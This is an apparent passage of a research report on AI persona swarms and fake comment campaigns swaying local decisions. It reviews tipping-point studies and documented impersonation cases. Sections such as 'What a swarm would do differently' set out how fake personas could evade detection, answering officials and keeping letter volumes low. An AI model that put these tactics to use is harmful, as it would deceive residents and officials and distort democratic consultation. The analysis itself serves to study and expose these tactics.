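The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described self-silencing as a spiral. People who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view look rarer, so more of the people who share it keep quiet too.

In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) asked members of political communities on Reddit how likely they would be to post an opinion on subjects such as abortion rights or military spending, and whether they thought most of the community agreed with them. Members said they would be likely to post in 47.2% of cases where they thought they were in the majority, and in 27.9% of cases where they didn't.

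The final sample was 439 answers from 58 people about what they would do in an imagined situation. The study did not randomly assign people to feel outnumbered, so those who felt that way may have differed in other ways. Still, what people post can differ from what their community thinks. On Reddit's main American politics forum, 74.4% of the links members shared leaned liberal, but only 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal.

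A simulation suggests that a few fake accounts may be enough to start a spiral of silence. In *Are social bots a real threat?*, Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019) found that bots making up 2–4% of participants in a highly polarised network could be enough to reverse the apparent majority in two out of three cases, depending on where the bots sat in the network and how densely connected it was. A small number of bots presumably has the most effect when the two camps are close in size, so it may help the developer less, because most informed residents oppose the developer at the start.

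Fake accounts tend to have little direct contact with real users, but Keijzer and Mäs argue in *The strength of weak bots* that they may still do harm. In their model, a bot with weak influence can spread its view further than a forceful one, because the people it reaches stay close enough in opinion to their friends to keep influencing them.

### Overturning a convention

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined how large a determined minority must be to change what everyone else does. The experiment divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round, the software paired them at random, and both partners typed a name for the face. They gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

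Then the researchers' confederates, whom participants couldn't tell apart from ordinary players, all began typing a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In all five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the other players switched. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

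A simple model can explain why the change is so abrupt. At the start, everyone in a large group says the name A. Then a share *c* of the group, the committed minority, begins saying B and never changes. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker says a name to a randomly chosen hearer. An ordinary speaker says whichever name they heard most often in their last 12 turns as hearer. The hearer remembers the name they just heard and forgets the oldest one. Each ordinary person therefore says either A or B at any given time, and can switch as their memory changes.

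If *x* is the share of ordinary people currently saying B, the chance that the next name someone hears is B is:

*q* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*x*

Let *f*(*q*) be the chance that B makes up most of the 12 names in someone's memory, with a coin flip to settle ties. *f*(*q*) is about 1% when *q* is 0.20, 3% when *q* is 0.25 and 25% when *q* is 0.40.

If the committed minority is 20% of the group, *q* starts at 0.20. About 1% of ordinary people happen to hear mostly B and begin saying it. This raises *q* to 0.21, which converts a few more people, but each gain is smaller than the last, and the process stalls with fewer than 2% converted. If the minority is 25%, about 3% convert at first. This raises *q* to 0.28, then 0.29, then 0.30, and it keeps rising until everyone says B.

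The threshold is the smallest minority for which the process never stalls. For every value of *q* below 1, the next value must be higher than the current one, which requires:

*c* > (*q* − *f*(*q*)) / (1 − *f*(*q*))

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.242 when *q* is about 0.32, so the threshold is 24.2%. Centola and colleagues got the same figure from their simulations.

The 24.2% threshold depends on the memory of 12, which Centola and colleagues chose because it predicted about 80% of their participants' choices. With a memory of 100, people are rarely misled by chance runs of B, and the threshold rises to 40%. If people value agreeing on B twice as much as agreeing on A, the threshold falls below 10%.

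*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) presents an older model in which the threshold is also about 10%. In this model, a person can hold both opinions at once and drops the old one after hearing the new one twice in a row. Xie and colleagues consider the model suitable for situations where people lose little by changing their opinion. Published estimates of the threshold range from 3.5% to 40%, according to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024).

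### Groups that include AI agents

The threshold varies even more when all the members are language models. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this by letting groups of agents settle on one of two letters, then adding agents that always used the other. To overturn the convention, the added agents had to make up anywhere from 2% of the group, or about one agent in 48, to 67%. The share depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with, because the models collectively favoured one letter. In some groups running Llama 3.1, the agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any added agents.

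Ashery and colleagues do not treat their agents as stand-ins for people. Their results give the developer another reason not to trust a simulated town, since switching models could change the number of personas that seem necessary from a handful to a majority.

An experiment with mixed groups is closer to the developer's situation. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds, with random partners whose identity they didn't know, and measured how similar the final descriptions were.

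| AI agents in the group | Similarity of final descriptions (1 = identical) | Compared with people only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | – |
| 3 of 24 | 0.75 | 8% higher |
| 8 of 24 | 0.53 | 23% lower |
| 12 of 24 | 0.59 | 15% lower |
| 18 of 24 | 0.725 | 4% higher |

Three agents mostly adapted to the people and helped them agree. Eight or twelve agents made it harder for the group to agree. With eighteen, the group agreed again, but on the agents' kind of description. The agents listed triangles and squares, while people had tended to see something like a sitting rabbit. The people in that group were also less satisfied with the result.

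The agents made up a third of the group, well above Centola's threshold, but they produced disagreement instead of a takeover. Unlike in Centola's experiment, the agents weren't all promoting one answer, and the group had no settled convention to overturn. When Chen, Liu and colleagues instructed the eight agents to stick to their own wording, the agents had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions, but the group agreed even less.

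Participants were less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI. This resistance disappeared in the group with eighteen agents, but the evidence is weak because that group had only six people. If the developer's personas pass as people, they avoid this resistance.

### Fourteen personas among 2,000 members

Suppose the town's online group has 2,000 members, of whom only 40 post regularly. The developer adds 14 personas that post as often as the regulars. These personas are 0.7% of the members but 26% of the regular posters. It would take 667 personas to make up a quarter of the members.

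Residents scrolling through the group see posts, not the membership list, so the 26% matters more for what they think their neighbours believe. But 14 personas would not necessarily tip the group. In the model, the process keeps going because converts start saying B to other people, and members who never post can't do that. If the 40 regulars don't change their position, only 26% of what the silent members read will favour the data centre, and by the model's rule only about 4% of the silent members would switch to supporting it.

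The personas could have a larger effect on who speaks. Suppose that 24 of the regulars oppose the data centre, 16 support it, and all of them post at the rates Zhao and colleagues reported for people who feel they are in the majority or the minority.

| Situation | Opponents posting | Real supporters posting | Personas posting | Opponents' share of voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the personas arrive | 11.3 | 4.5 | 0 | 72% |
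| Personas join in | 11.3 | 4.5 | 14 | 38% |
| Regulars now think most people support the plan | 6.7 | 7.6 | 14 | 24% |
| Platform removes the personas, but beliefs stay the same | 6.7 | 7.6 | 0 | 47% |

Opposition among the regulars stays at 60%. Most of the apparent change in opinion comes from the personas' own posts, and opponents who go quiet in response add to it. Some of the damage remains after the personas are gone, at least until the opponents realise how many others share their view.

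The example assumes that everyone believes all 14 personas are real residents, which would be hard to bring about among 40 people who know one another's names. It also assumes that regulars judge local opinion entirely from the group.

### From naming a face to opposing a data centre

Participants in Centola's experiment had no reason to care whether the face was called Mary, but they lost money whenever they failed to match their partners. The incentives in a rezoning are nearly the opposite. A resident who lives beside the farmland cares a great deal about the outcome, and disagreeing with a neighbour is awkward at worst.

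The experiment also measured only what people typed. A player could switch to the new name without believing anything new, so the results are better evidence of what people will go along with in public than of what they think.

Prior views make a group harder to tip, though perhaps not by much. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, a committed minority could still win when everyone else valued the old convention twice as highly as the new one. But some residents will never switch. If 30% of the group always says A, the calculation above gives a threshold of just over 30% instead of 24%, and the minority can convert only those open to changing. A town with an organised opposition could easily have that many residents who never switch.

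*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, describes a laboratory experiment in which participants had something at stake. Their preferences changed gradually, and they had to weigh the benefit of abandoning a norm against the pressure to conform. This is closer to politics, but the pressure came from real participants whose own preferences were also changing. The experiment doesn't show whether invented people could produce the same change when real people's preferences don't change.

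Contact outside the online group probably protects residents most. Participants in the naming game could not discuss it with each other, but residents talk at school gates and see yard signs. If half of what a resident hears about the data centre comes from such places, where there are no personas, then personas that make up 26% of the voices online make up only 13% of the voices that resident hears overall. A newcomer who works elsewhere and knows the town mainly through its online group is less protected.

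The evidence that a false majority silences people is therefore better than the evidence that it changes their minds. Staying out of an unpleasant thread is also much easier for a resident than adopting a new opinion. Silence could also be enough for the developer, which needs the council to hear few objections but doesn't need residents to support the data centre.

### When residents find out

If residents discover the personas, they may start to doubt real people too. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that after moderators revealed the University of Zurich's covert accounts on Reddit, some members asked whether the researchers could be sure their accounts had been arguing with people rather than other bots.

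Researchers have seen signs of this wider doubt in several settings. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing aid for mental-health forums, a few participants predicted that people who knew the tool existed would begin to doubt even comments written without it, though the study did not measure this effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises research showing that people trust AI-written text less when they believe it is mixed in with human writing and can't tell which is which. Members of an online group that has just lost 14 members to an investigation are in that position.

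*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested what happens when people learn that an AI agent has been manipulating them. Some participants used an interface that exposed the agent's tactics during the conversation, while others learned its true incentive only afterwards. Both groups came to trust AI in general less. The experiment measured trust in AI, but a town has more to lose if residents stop trusting one another.

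Suspicion also often falls on the wrong accounts. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analysed more than a million checks that people ran on Twitter accounts between 2020 and 2023, using a public bot-detection tool. The typical account they checked was nearly four years old, about twice the age of the typical account on the platform, and had more followers. Only 4.4% of the checked accounts were a month old or younger. People mostly checked established accounts that posted a lot, which in a town's group are the 40 regulars.

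The checks had some value, since accounts that several people had checked independently scored higher for automation and were more likely to be suspended. But the data end in June 2023, before language models made convincing personas easy to create, and people may now find it harder to pick out automated accounts.

Exposing only some of the personas could make the rest more believable. Elmas cites an experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan in which labelling some content as AI-generated made the unlabelled content nearby seem more authentic. Residents who see a platform remove 50 of the developer's 200 personas might conclude that it has dealt with the problem, and trust the remaining 150 more.

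Earlier research that Elmas describes found that people increasingly use "bot" as an insult to discredit others in political arguments. Once residents know that fake accounts have been active, the developer's supporters could dismiss a real, angry neighbour as another bot. She may have trouble proving them wrong if she rarely posts and few people know her.

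## Mass messages to local agencies

The developer could also write to officials in residents' names without involving the residents. Public agencies take comments from people their staff have never met, and often accept an email without checking who sent it. Campaigners were exploiting this before language models could write a convincing letter. In three local campaigns from 2025, residents denied writing messages that officials had received in their names. Their denials are fairly good evidence of impersonation, but they don't show that AI wrote the messages.

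### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. These rules kept internet providers from favouring or blocking particular websites. Between April and October the commission received a record 22 million comments, about 17 million of them for repeal and 5 million against. In December it voted 3–2 to repeal the rules.

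Researchers soon alleged that hundreds of thousands of the comments carried false names. At least ten comments used the name Elvis Presley. Some names were made up, and others belonged to real people whose email and postal addresses had been stolen.

Repetitive text exposed the largest campaigns. Weiss explains in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* that the programs behind them filled slots in a template with phrases of similar meaning, so a sentence might open with "I strongly", "I want to" or "I'd like to". A sentence with eight slots and three options for each has 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. Two such sentences together have about 43 million, enough to give every comment its own wording. But anyone who works out which phrases are interchangeable can trace all the versions back to one template, as the researcher Jeff Kao did for a campaign of 1.3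 million comments.

Twenty campaigns produced 17 million of the 22 million comments. Probably fewer than 4% of the total were unique and authentic, and by some estimates over 99% of those opposed repeal.

Many people willingly sign form letters, so a copied comment isn't necessarily fake. To prove fraud, an investigator has to show that the named person didn't agree to the message. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article, reports around 18 million fake comments. Millions came from one college student, and half a million from Russian email addresses. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, fined several "lead generators", companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. Together, they had impersonated millions of real people.

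The fakes probably didn't decide the vote, since the commission had proposed the repeal before any of them arrived.

### A thousand comments from a small language model

In October 2019 Max Weiss tested whether a program could avoid the repetition that had exposed the net neutrality campaigns. Weiss further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on older public comments. The program then wrote comments on Idaho's request to change Medicaid, its health insurance for people on low incomes, and submitted them to the federal website.

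Over four days the website accepted 1,001 of these comments, 55.3% of the 1,810 it received in total. Weiss stopped submitting them once they were a majority, and formally withdrew them.

The comments discussed the number of people who would lose coverage, the cost to the government and the extra paperwork. Some described personal experiences that the model had made up. Weiss had 108 online workers practise on easier examples, then asked them to judge whether a human or a machine had written each comment. They classified the machine-written comments correctly 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing.

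Agency staff who read comments as part of their job might have done better, but the models available to the developer in 2026 write far better than the smallest GPT-2.

The test provides little evidence about influence, because Weiss withdrew the comments before anyone could act on them. Federal agencies must consider relevant comments, but no single comment obliges them to do anything, and an argument doesn't become stronger when many people repeat it. Elected members of a local board have more reason to care how many people write to them, since those people may vote in their elections.

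### Southern California's gas-heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules, 1111 and 1121, that would have shifted sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models. The rules would have set manufacturers a target of 30% zero-emission sales in 2027, rising to 90% by 2036. Gas models would have stayed on sale, with a fee starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace.

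Staff had spent nearly two years on the rules. They estimated that the rules would eventually cut smog-forming emissions by 6 tons a day and prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. It usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. The board then rejected the rules 7 to 5, against its staff's recommendation, and sent them back to a committee.

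Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints the Los Angeles Times investigation that traced the emails through public records to CiviClick, which sells software for mass letter-writing and calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which publicly opposed the rules. Klink didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign, and the client list alone doesn't show that the gas company did.

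### Whether the senders agreed

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the campaign had contacted more than half a million people from the company's "database of advocates". If those people sent 20,000 messages, the response rate was about 4%. That would be remarkable among strangers, but these people had presumably supported similar causes before, and some may have written more than once, so the volume alone doesn't show that anyone faked the emails.

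Staff had better reasons for suspicion. The agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, received an email thanking him for opposing a rule that his agency had drafted. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address could be innocent, since letter-writing software may send users' messages from its own address.

Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three had no knowledge of one. The agency said it couldn't draw a conclusion about the whole batch from so few replies, which is right, because nobody knows why the other 167 people didn't respond. A Sierra Club campaigner also contacted supposed senders and reached four, who all said they hadn't written, according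 to QOSHE. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, had a motive to look for denials.

CiviClick denies that it sent any email without consent. Klink says the campaign informed residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board. That may well be true for some residents, since two people confirmed their letters. But others denied sending theirs, so at least a few emails were probably false, and the agency can't say whether the number is closer to ten or ten thousand.

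### Whether AI wrote the emails

The first reports said an AI-powered platform had generated the messages, and headlines shortened this to "AI-generated comments". Even the original article said it wasn't clear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since told the Los Angeles Times and Canary Media, where Takemura's article appeared, that the company didn't use its AI tools in this campaign.

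CiviClick does sell such tools. One drafts an email from a supporter's answers to a few questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their household budget. Another predicts how likely someone is to respond to a campaign. If a campaign used only the second tool, the emails would show no sign of it.

Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaigner, says he is "highly skeptical" of the denial. The agency found the emails' language and metadata suspicious but didn't conclude that AI had written the emails. In June 2026, Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* still reported that many people believed AI agents had affected the vote. That belief seems to rest on the early reports and CiviClick's own advertising. Unless the company's records show otherwise, AI authorship remains a reasonable but unconfirmed suspicion.

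Whether a model wrote a message also matters less than whether the named sender consented to it. If a resident asks for a draft, reads it and sends it, the board learns what that resident thinks, even if a model wrote every word. An email sent in the name of someone who never heard of the rules misleads the board, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Whether the emails swayed the board

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform had "made the ultimate difference" and that the volume of email had helped change the outcome. Both accounts deserve somewhat less weight because the insiders worked at an agency whose staff had just lost a vote on their own proposal, and Klink was speaking in what amounts to an advert.

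In Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), a UCLA writer who watched the meeting recalls that many board members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. Carlos Rodriguez, the mayor pro tem of Yorba Linda, said some of his constituents were "ready to run him out of town". He could have got that impression from the emails or from angry people in Yorba Linda.

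Some opponents were certainly real people. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and the Legal Planet writer, who favoured the rules, thought all the speakers were real. Many opponents worried about the cost of new appliances and home upgrades, or about strain on the power grid.

The board also faced a legal threat from the federal prosecutor Bill Essayli, who warned its members in the weeks before the vote that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. They had reason to take this seriously, because in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings.

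By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. Several board members hold local office, so a resolution from a neighbouring city council may influence them more than many similar emails. But this opposition was linked to the campaign. Klink describes the emails as one part of a larger outreach effort, and Takemura reports that the gas company and its allies had encouraged mayors to write letters, testify and pass resolutions, partly by spreading misleading information about the rules.

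If two of the seven members who voted no had voted yes, the rules would have passed 7–5. The emails could plausibly have changed two votes, but so could the prosecutor's letter or the resolutions. The board received all of these at once, all in favor of the same outcome, so nobody can tell which of them it could have withstood.

The board would have learned little about public opinion even if every email had been genuine. Twenty thousand people are about one in 850 district residents, and CiviClick had contacted people on a list of likely supporters. The number seemed enormous only because the agency usually heard from far fewer people.

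### Eighty-five emails in the Bay Area

A smaller campaign targeted the Bay Area Air District, which regulates air pollution in nine counties around San Francisco. The Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include charities, retailers, technology firms and oil companies, wanted the district to study the economic effects of every new rule before adopting it. It hired Speak4, whose software lets people send letters to officials, and gathered supporters through a group it called the Common Sense Coalition.

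Unlike comments posted on a website, the emails went directly to board members, so the public couldn't read them. The Energy and Policy Institute, which investigates the fossil-fuel industry, obtained 85 of them through a public records request. Caltrain's *Correspondence as of March 13, 2026* (2026) reproduces the San Francisco Chronicle investigation that followed, because someone had sent the article to the railway's board under the heading "Stolen emails used to lobby board".

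All 85 emails were addressed to the air district's chair, Lynda Hopkins, between 12 November and 19 December 2025, and each followed one of five templates. In interviews, ten of the people named as senders said they hadn't sent the emails or agreed to the use of their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis, said of his letter, "This was forged." Those ten are about 12% of the 85, and the true share could be higher if the newspaper didn't reach everyone.

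The council says neither it nor Speak4 submitted letters on anyone's behalf. Its spokesperson, Rufus Jeffris, said a person had to enter a name, an email address and a zip code and press send to start a letter. Speak4 didn't respond to the Chronicle. Jeffris's account and the residents' denials could both be accurate. He didn't mention any check that people entered their own details, so someone else could have typed in Clewis's name. It isn't known who would have done so or where they got the names.

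Speak4 advertises "AI-powered custom letters", but Jeffris says the campaign didn't use AI. The five templates are consistent with that denial, since a campaign paying for custom letters would have little reason to send the same text from 29 people.

On 2 September 2026 the board unanimously adopted a policy on economic analysis, as the campaign had asked. Bay Area Council's *Delivering Results* presents the vote as a success for its "intensive year-long advocacy campaign". Most of that campaign was presumably ordinary lobbying. The board also conceded little. Bay Area Air District's *Socioeconomic Impact Analysis Policy* explains that state law already required it to study the economic effects of its rules. The district had done so for at least a decade, and its staff were already drafting a formal policy when the Chronicle published its story.

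The same board resisted industry pressure on a more contested question. In May 2026 it went ahead with a separate rule on pollution from home water heaters, according to *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026), a statement from Evergreen Action, a group that supported the rule.

The news of the disputed emails therefore didn't stop the policy they supported. The board may have decided that the request was reasonable even though someone had forged a few letters supporting it. This is encouraging for the developer, because a campaign can still lead to the desired decision after officials detect it.

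### Commissioners who wrote back

In Forsyth County, North Carolina, officials caught the emails themselves. Williams, an energy company, wanted to lay 24 miles of new gas pipe alongside its existing Transco pipeline in the area. Approval was up to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, not the county. But developers and their opponents both seek resolutions from local boards to present to the commission as the community's view.

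From early July 2025, the seven county commissioners received between 1,000 and 1,500 nearly identical emails in favour of the project. One commissioner, Dan Besse, realised that something was odd when he opened a message from "sexdemon@mocospace.com" (Soraghan, 2025, *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*). Other messages arrived at three in the morning.

Two commissioners replied to some of the senders, and the few who answered said they hadn't written and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. "They didn't know who Transco was," Don Martin, the board's Republican chair, told a Williams employee at a public meeting in August.

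Williams gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. A corporate representative said residents had sent the messages themselves from a web page, after a chance to check the draft, and that some might have forgotten doing so. Mike Atchie, the employee at the meeting, said Williams had asked "groups" that support natural gas to contact officials. When Besse asked whether the senders had agreed to this particular message, Atchie replied that they opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". He apologised and said the company had asked the groups to stop.

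If Atchie was right, people who had once ticked a box in favour of reliable energy were later counted as supporters of a pipeline they had never heard of. That would explain the denials without any stolen identities, though it is hardly better for the commissioners. It seems less likely that people simply forgot sending the messages, since Martin told Carolina Political Review (*A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired*) that nobody in earlier mass-email campaigns had ever written back to deny sending one.

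CiviClick delivered these emails too. Clevinger said that an unnamed third party had used the platform on behalf of Williams, and that his company was only "a conduit". CiviClick advertises an AI message generator and claims that legislative staff are 86% less likely to flag the generator's letters as form emails. The Forsyth emails were so alike that commissioners recognised them at once. Either the campaign didn't use the generator, or the generator works much less well than CiviClick claims.

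On 28 August the board, made up of four Republicans and three Democrats, voted unanimously for a resolution that raised safety and environmental concerns. It asked the federal agency to deny the permit unless Williams resolved them. Besse had doubted that such a resolution would get four votes, and thinks Williams "shot themselves in the foot". Martin said the emails made people wonder whether they could believe anything else the company told them.

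The resolution had causes besides the emails. It cites the danger of running the new pipe beside three others, the environmental effects and higher electricity rates. Neighbouring Guilford County had also passed a unanimous resolution in June, before the Forsyth emails began, so concern about the pipeline didn't depend on them. But Guilford's resolution was milder, and its board had seven Democrats and two Republicans. Forsyth's more Republican board then took a tougher position, which fits Besse's view that the emails backfired.

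### What a swarm would do differently

No one has shown that any of these local campaigns was an AI swarm. They sent messages from a central platform under real people's names, but nobody operated those people as personas. Officials exposed the Forsyth campaign by replying to the messages, which worked because the names belonged to residents who could be surprised to get a reply.

The developer's personas could answer officials who write back. If a commissioner replied to the retired teacher, the agent running that persona could thank him within the hour, mention her grandchildren and ask about the new road. Besse found it unusual that nobody thanked him for responding, and a swarm could send those thanks. It could also vary the letters, as Weiss's program did with a much weaker model. The agents would avoid the mistakes that made the Forsyth emails conspicuous, such as identical text and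 an absurd address.

When a letter is sent under a stolen identity, the real person can deny writing it. An invented teacher can't be exposed that way, but she has no house, no entry on the voter roll and no neighbours who have met her. A commissioner could learn more by asking to meet the sender in person than by sending an email.

Senders can also choose how many messages to send. The South Coast emails stood out because there were thousands of times more than usual. In a zoning case that normally attracts six letters, the developer might do better with fifteen good ones than with 1,500, because fifteen wouldn't make anyone suspicious.

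### Real residents with AI drafts

AI can also increase the number of messages without inventing or impersonating anyone. Objector, a British service, drafts planning objections for residents. A resident who signs one is exercising an ordinary right, much as if a lawyer or a well-informed neighbour had helped write it. Where planners judge objections by their grounds, this help could matter a great deal to someone who has a valid complaint but doesn't know how to express it in planning terms.

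Services like this can still overwhelm a planning office. Planning Magazine describes a British AI service that lets a citizen register an objection to, for example, housing projects, and automatically sends it to every project under review. The citizen is real and has agreed to this, but may never have looked at most of the plans. This is close to Atchie's "holistic" consent, except that the citizen knows letters will go out.

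Companies can use the same technique. In August 2026 Neighbors for Strong Communities, the nonprofit that had texted Knox County residents about licence-plate cameras, texted Californians about Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. According to The Contrarian, it told them that Paramount might leave the state, taking thousands of jobs, unless the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, settled a lawsuit against the takeover. On its website, the group suggested that visitors describe how they or someone close to them had lost a job, and the site used what they typed to prepare a personalised message to Bonta.

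A letter about the writer's own hardship is hard to recognise as part of a campaign, and the hardship may be real. If an official called to check, the writer could truthfully confirm sending it.

### Requests for an investigation

In March 2026, 22 California state and local officials wrote to Bonta and four district attorneys, asking them to investigate who paid for the two air-district campaigns and whether anyone broke the law. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* announced the letter. The officials are critics of the campaigns, and the letter's heading repeats the disputed claim that AI generated the South Coast comments.

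Takemura reported in the middle of that month that nobody had opened a formal investigation. In June, Planning Magazine still reported only calls for an investigation and the South Coast agency's own inconclusive review. A state senator had meanwhile introduced SB 1159, a bill to clarify that AI systems don't count as members of the public. A prosecutor could demand CiviClick's and Speak4's records, which would probably show who entered the names and whether a model wrote the text. Journalists and agency staff have had to rely on residents who answer their messages.

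Reporters have since described the practice as widespread. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report from June, which found that energy projects and environmental rules were drawing high volumes of comments, "often generated with the help of automation tools and artificial intelligence". That phrase could describe anything from a web form that fills in a resident's name to a model that makes up the resident. Some agencies were considering screening out comments that AI may have written. Such a screen would not have caught the Bay Area templates if, as the council says, no AI was involved, and it could reject a comment from a real resident who had used a chatbot to correct her grammar.

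### The cases side by side

| Target | Volume | Evidence of false identity | Evidence of AI | Outcome | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Communications Commission, 2017 | 22 million comments | Strong: around 18 million fakes, and fines for impersonation | The largest campaigns used templates with swapped phrases | Commission repealed net neutrality, 3–2 | It had proposed the repeal itself |
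| Idaho Medicaid request, 2019 (a test) | 1,001 of 1,810 comments | Certain: one program sent them all | Certain: Weiss used GPT-2 | Weiss withdrew the comments | Does not apply |
| South Coast air district, 2025 | Over 20,000 emails | Three of five people who answered the agency denied writing; four more denials to a Sierra Club campaigner | Disputed: CiviClick sells AI tools but denies using them here | Board rejected the gas-heater rules, 7–5 | Federal legal threat, worries about cost, opposition from almost 40 local governments |
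| Bay Area air district, 2025 | 85 emails obtained | Ten people denied writing | Weak: five templates, and the council denies using AI | Board unanimously adopted the policy in September 2026 | State law already required the analysis; a year of lobbying |
| Forsyth County commissioners, 2025 | 1,000–1,500 emails | The few senders who replied to commissioners denied writing | Weak: CiviClick sells AI tools, but the emails were nearly identical | Board unanimously raised concerns about the pipeline | Safety, environmental effects, electricity rates |

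## How local officials respond to letters, lobbying and impersonation

Suppose the developer sends the planning board fifteen well-written letters from invented residents, and nobody suspects they are fake. Each of the seven members still has to decide whether the letters reflect what the town thinks, and whether that should affect the vote. They will compare the letters with everything else they have heard, much of it from people they have met.

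### Where officials learn what residents want

In 2018 researchers asked national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland to rank eight sources of information about what the public wants. *How politicians learn about public opinion* (Walgrave and Soontjens, 2023) reports complete rankings from 775 politicians. Scores could range from 1, if everyone ranked a source last, to 8, if everyone ranked it first.

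| Source of information | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| Direct contact with citizens | 6.34 |
| Traditional news media | 5.71 |
| Friends, family and acquaintances | 5.06 |
| Social movements and interest groups | 4.96 |
| Messages on social media | 3.90 |
| Polls by other organisations | 3.76 |
| Polls by the politician's own party | 3.70 |
| Talking to journalists | 2.56 |

The developer's personas would post mostly on social media, which politicians rank fairly low as a source of information. A letter might count as direct contact, but Walgrave and Soontjens discuss that category mainly as conversation. News media rank second, so a fake local newspaper may help the developer more than its modest readership suggests. In a town whose real paper has closed, board members probably rely more on people they know, who are the hardest source for an outsider to fake.

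These rankings show what politicians say they find useful. A board member who claims to ignore Facebook may still be rattled by an angry thread about her. The survey also left out town councillors, who have fewer constituents and can meet a larger share of them.

### How often they guess wrong

Politicians who talk to many citizens can still misjudge the public. *Inaccurate Politicians*, by Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, compared politicians' estimates of public support for eight policies with survey results. The 488 politicians who estimated general public opinion put the majority on the wrong side 29% of the time, compared with about 34% for ordinary citizens and 50% for coin flips. The politicians' estimates of support were off by an average of 17.6 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for citizens.

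About 70% of the wrong guesses about majority opinion concerned policies on which at least 60% of the public took the same side. The errors also tend to lean in one direction. Politicians in four countries thought voters were more conservative than they actually were (Pilet et al., 2023).

Local officials do about as well. Lucas, Sheffer and Loewen (2024), in *Pathways to Substantive Representation*, surveyed more than 700 Canadian mayors and councillors about nine issues, including urban sprawl and tax breaks for businesses. The officials identified the majority view in their own municipality 66% of the time. Long-serving officials were no more accurate than new ones, and the size of the municipality made little difference. But officials were 56 percentage points more likely to be right when residents were nearly unanimous than when they were evenly split. (Lucas and colleagues had to estimate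 opinion in each municipality from a national survey, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the estimates.)

The developer could exploit officials' uncertainty about what residents want, though less easily if residents already firmly oppose the data centre. The campaign would be most likely to succeed early, before most people have an opinion. Its success would be hard to prove, because officials misjudge their towns' views about a third of the time without anyone deceiving them. A board that wrongly thinks residents want a data centre may have reached that view by itself.

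### Which letters count

Some evidence suggests that planning decisions follow the comments officials receive. Alexander Sahn analysed 40,000 comments made at San Francisco's planning commission, according to California YIMBY (2024), a group that campaigns for more housing. The group's earlier summary of the research, *Stacking the Deck*, reports that decisions broadly matched commenters' preferences, and matched the views of neighbourhood and business groups more closely than those of housing groups. This doesn't prove that the comments changed votes, because commenters and commissioners may have noticed the same flaws in a project.

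A very large number of submissions can also overwhelm the people who read them. When a go-kart track in Sydney was at risk of losing its lease, its customers used AI to help make 3,682 submissions to the city council. The previous record was 800. The operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read them, according to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*. The submissions, which averaged about 94 words, showed that the track had many keen supporters, but many of them almost certainly repeated the same points.

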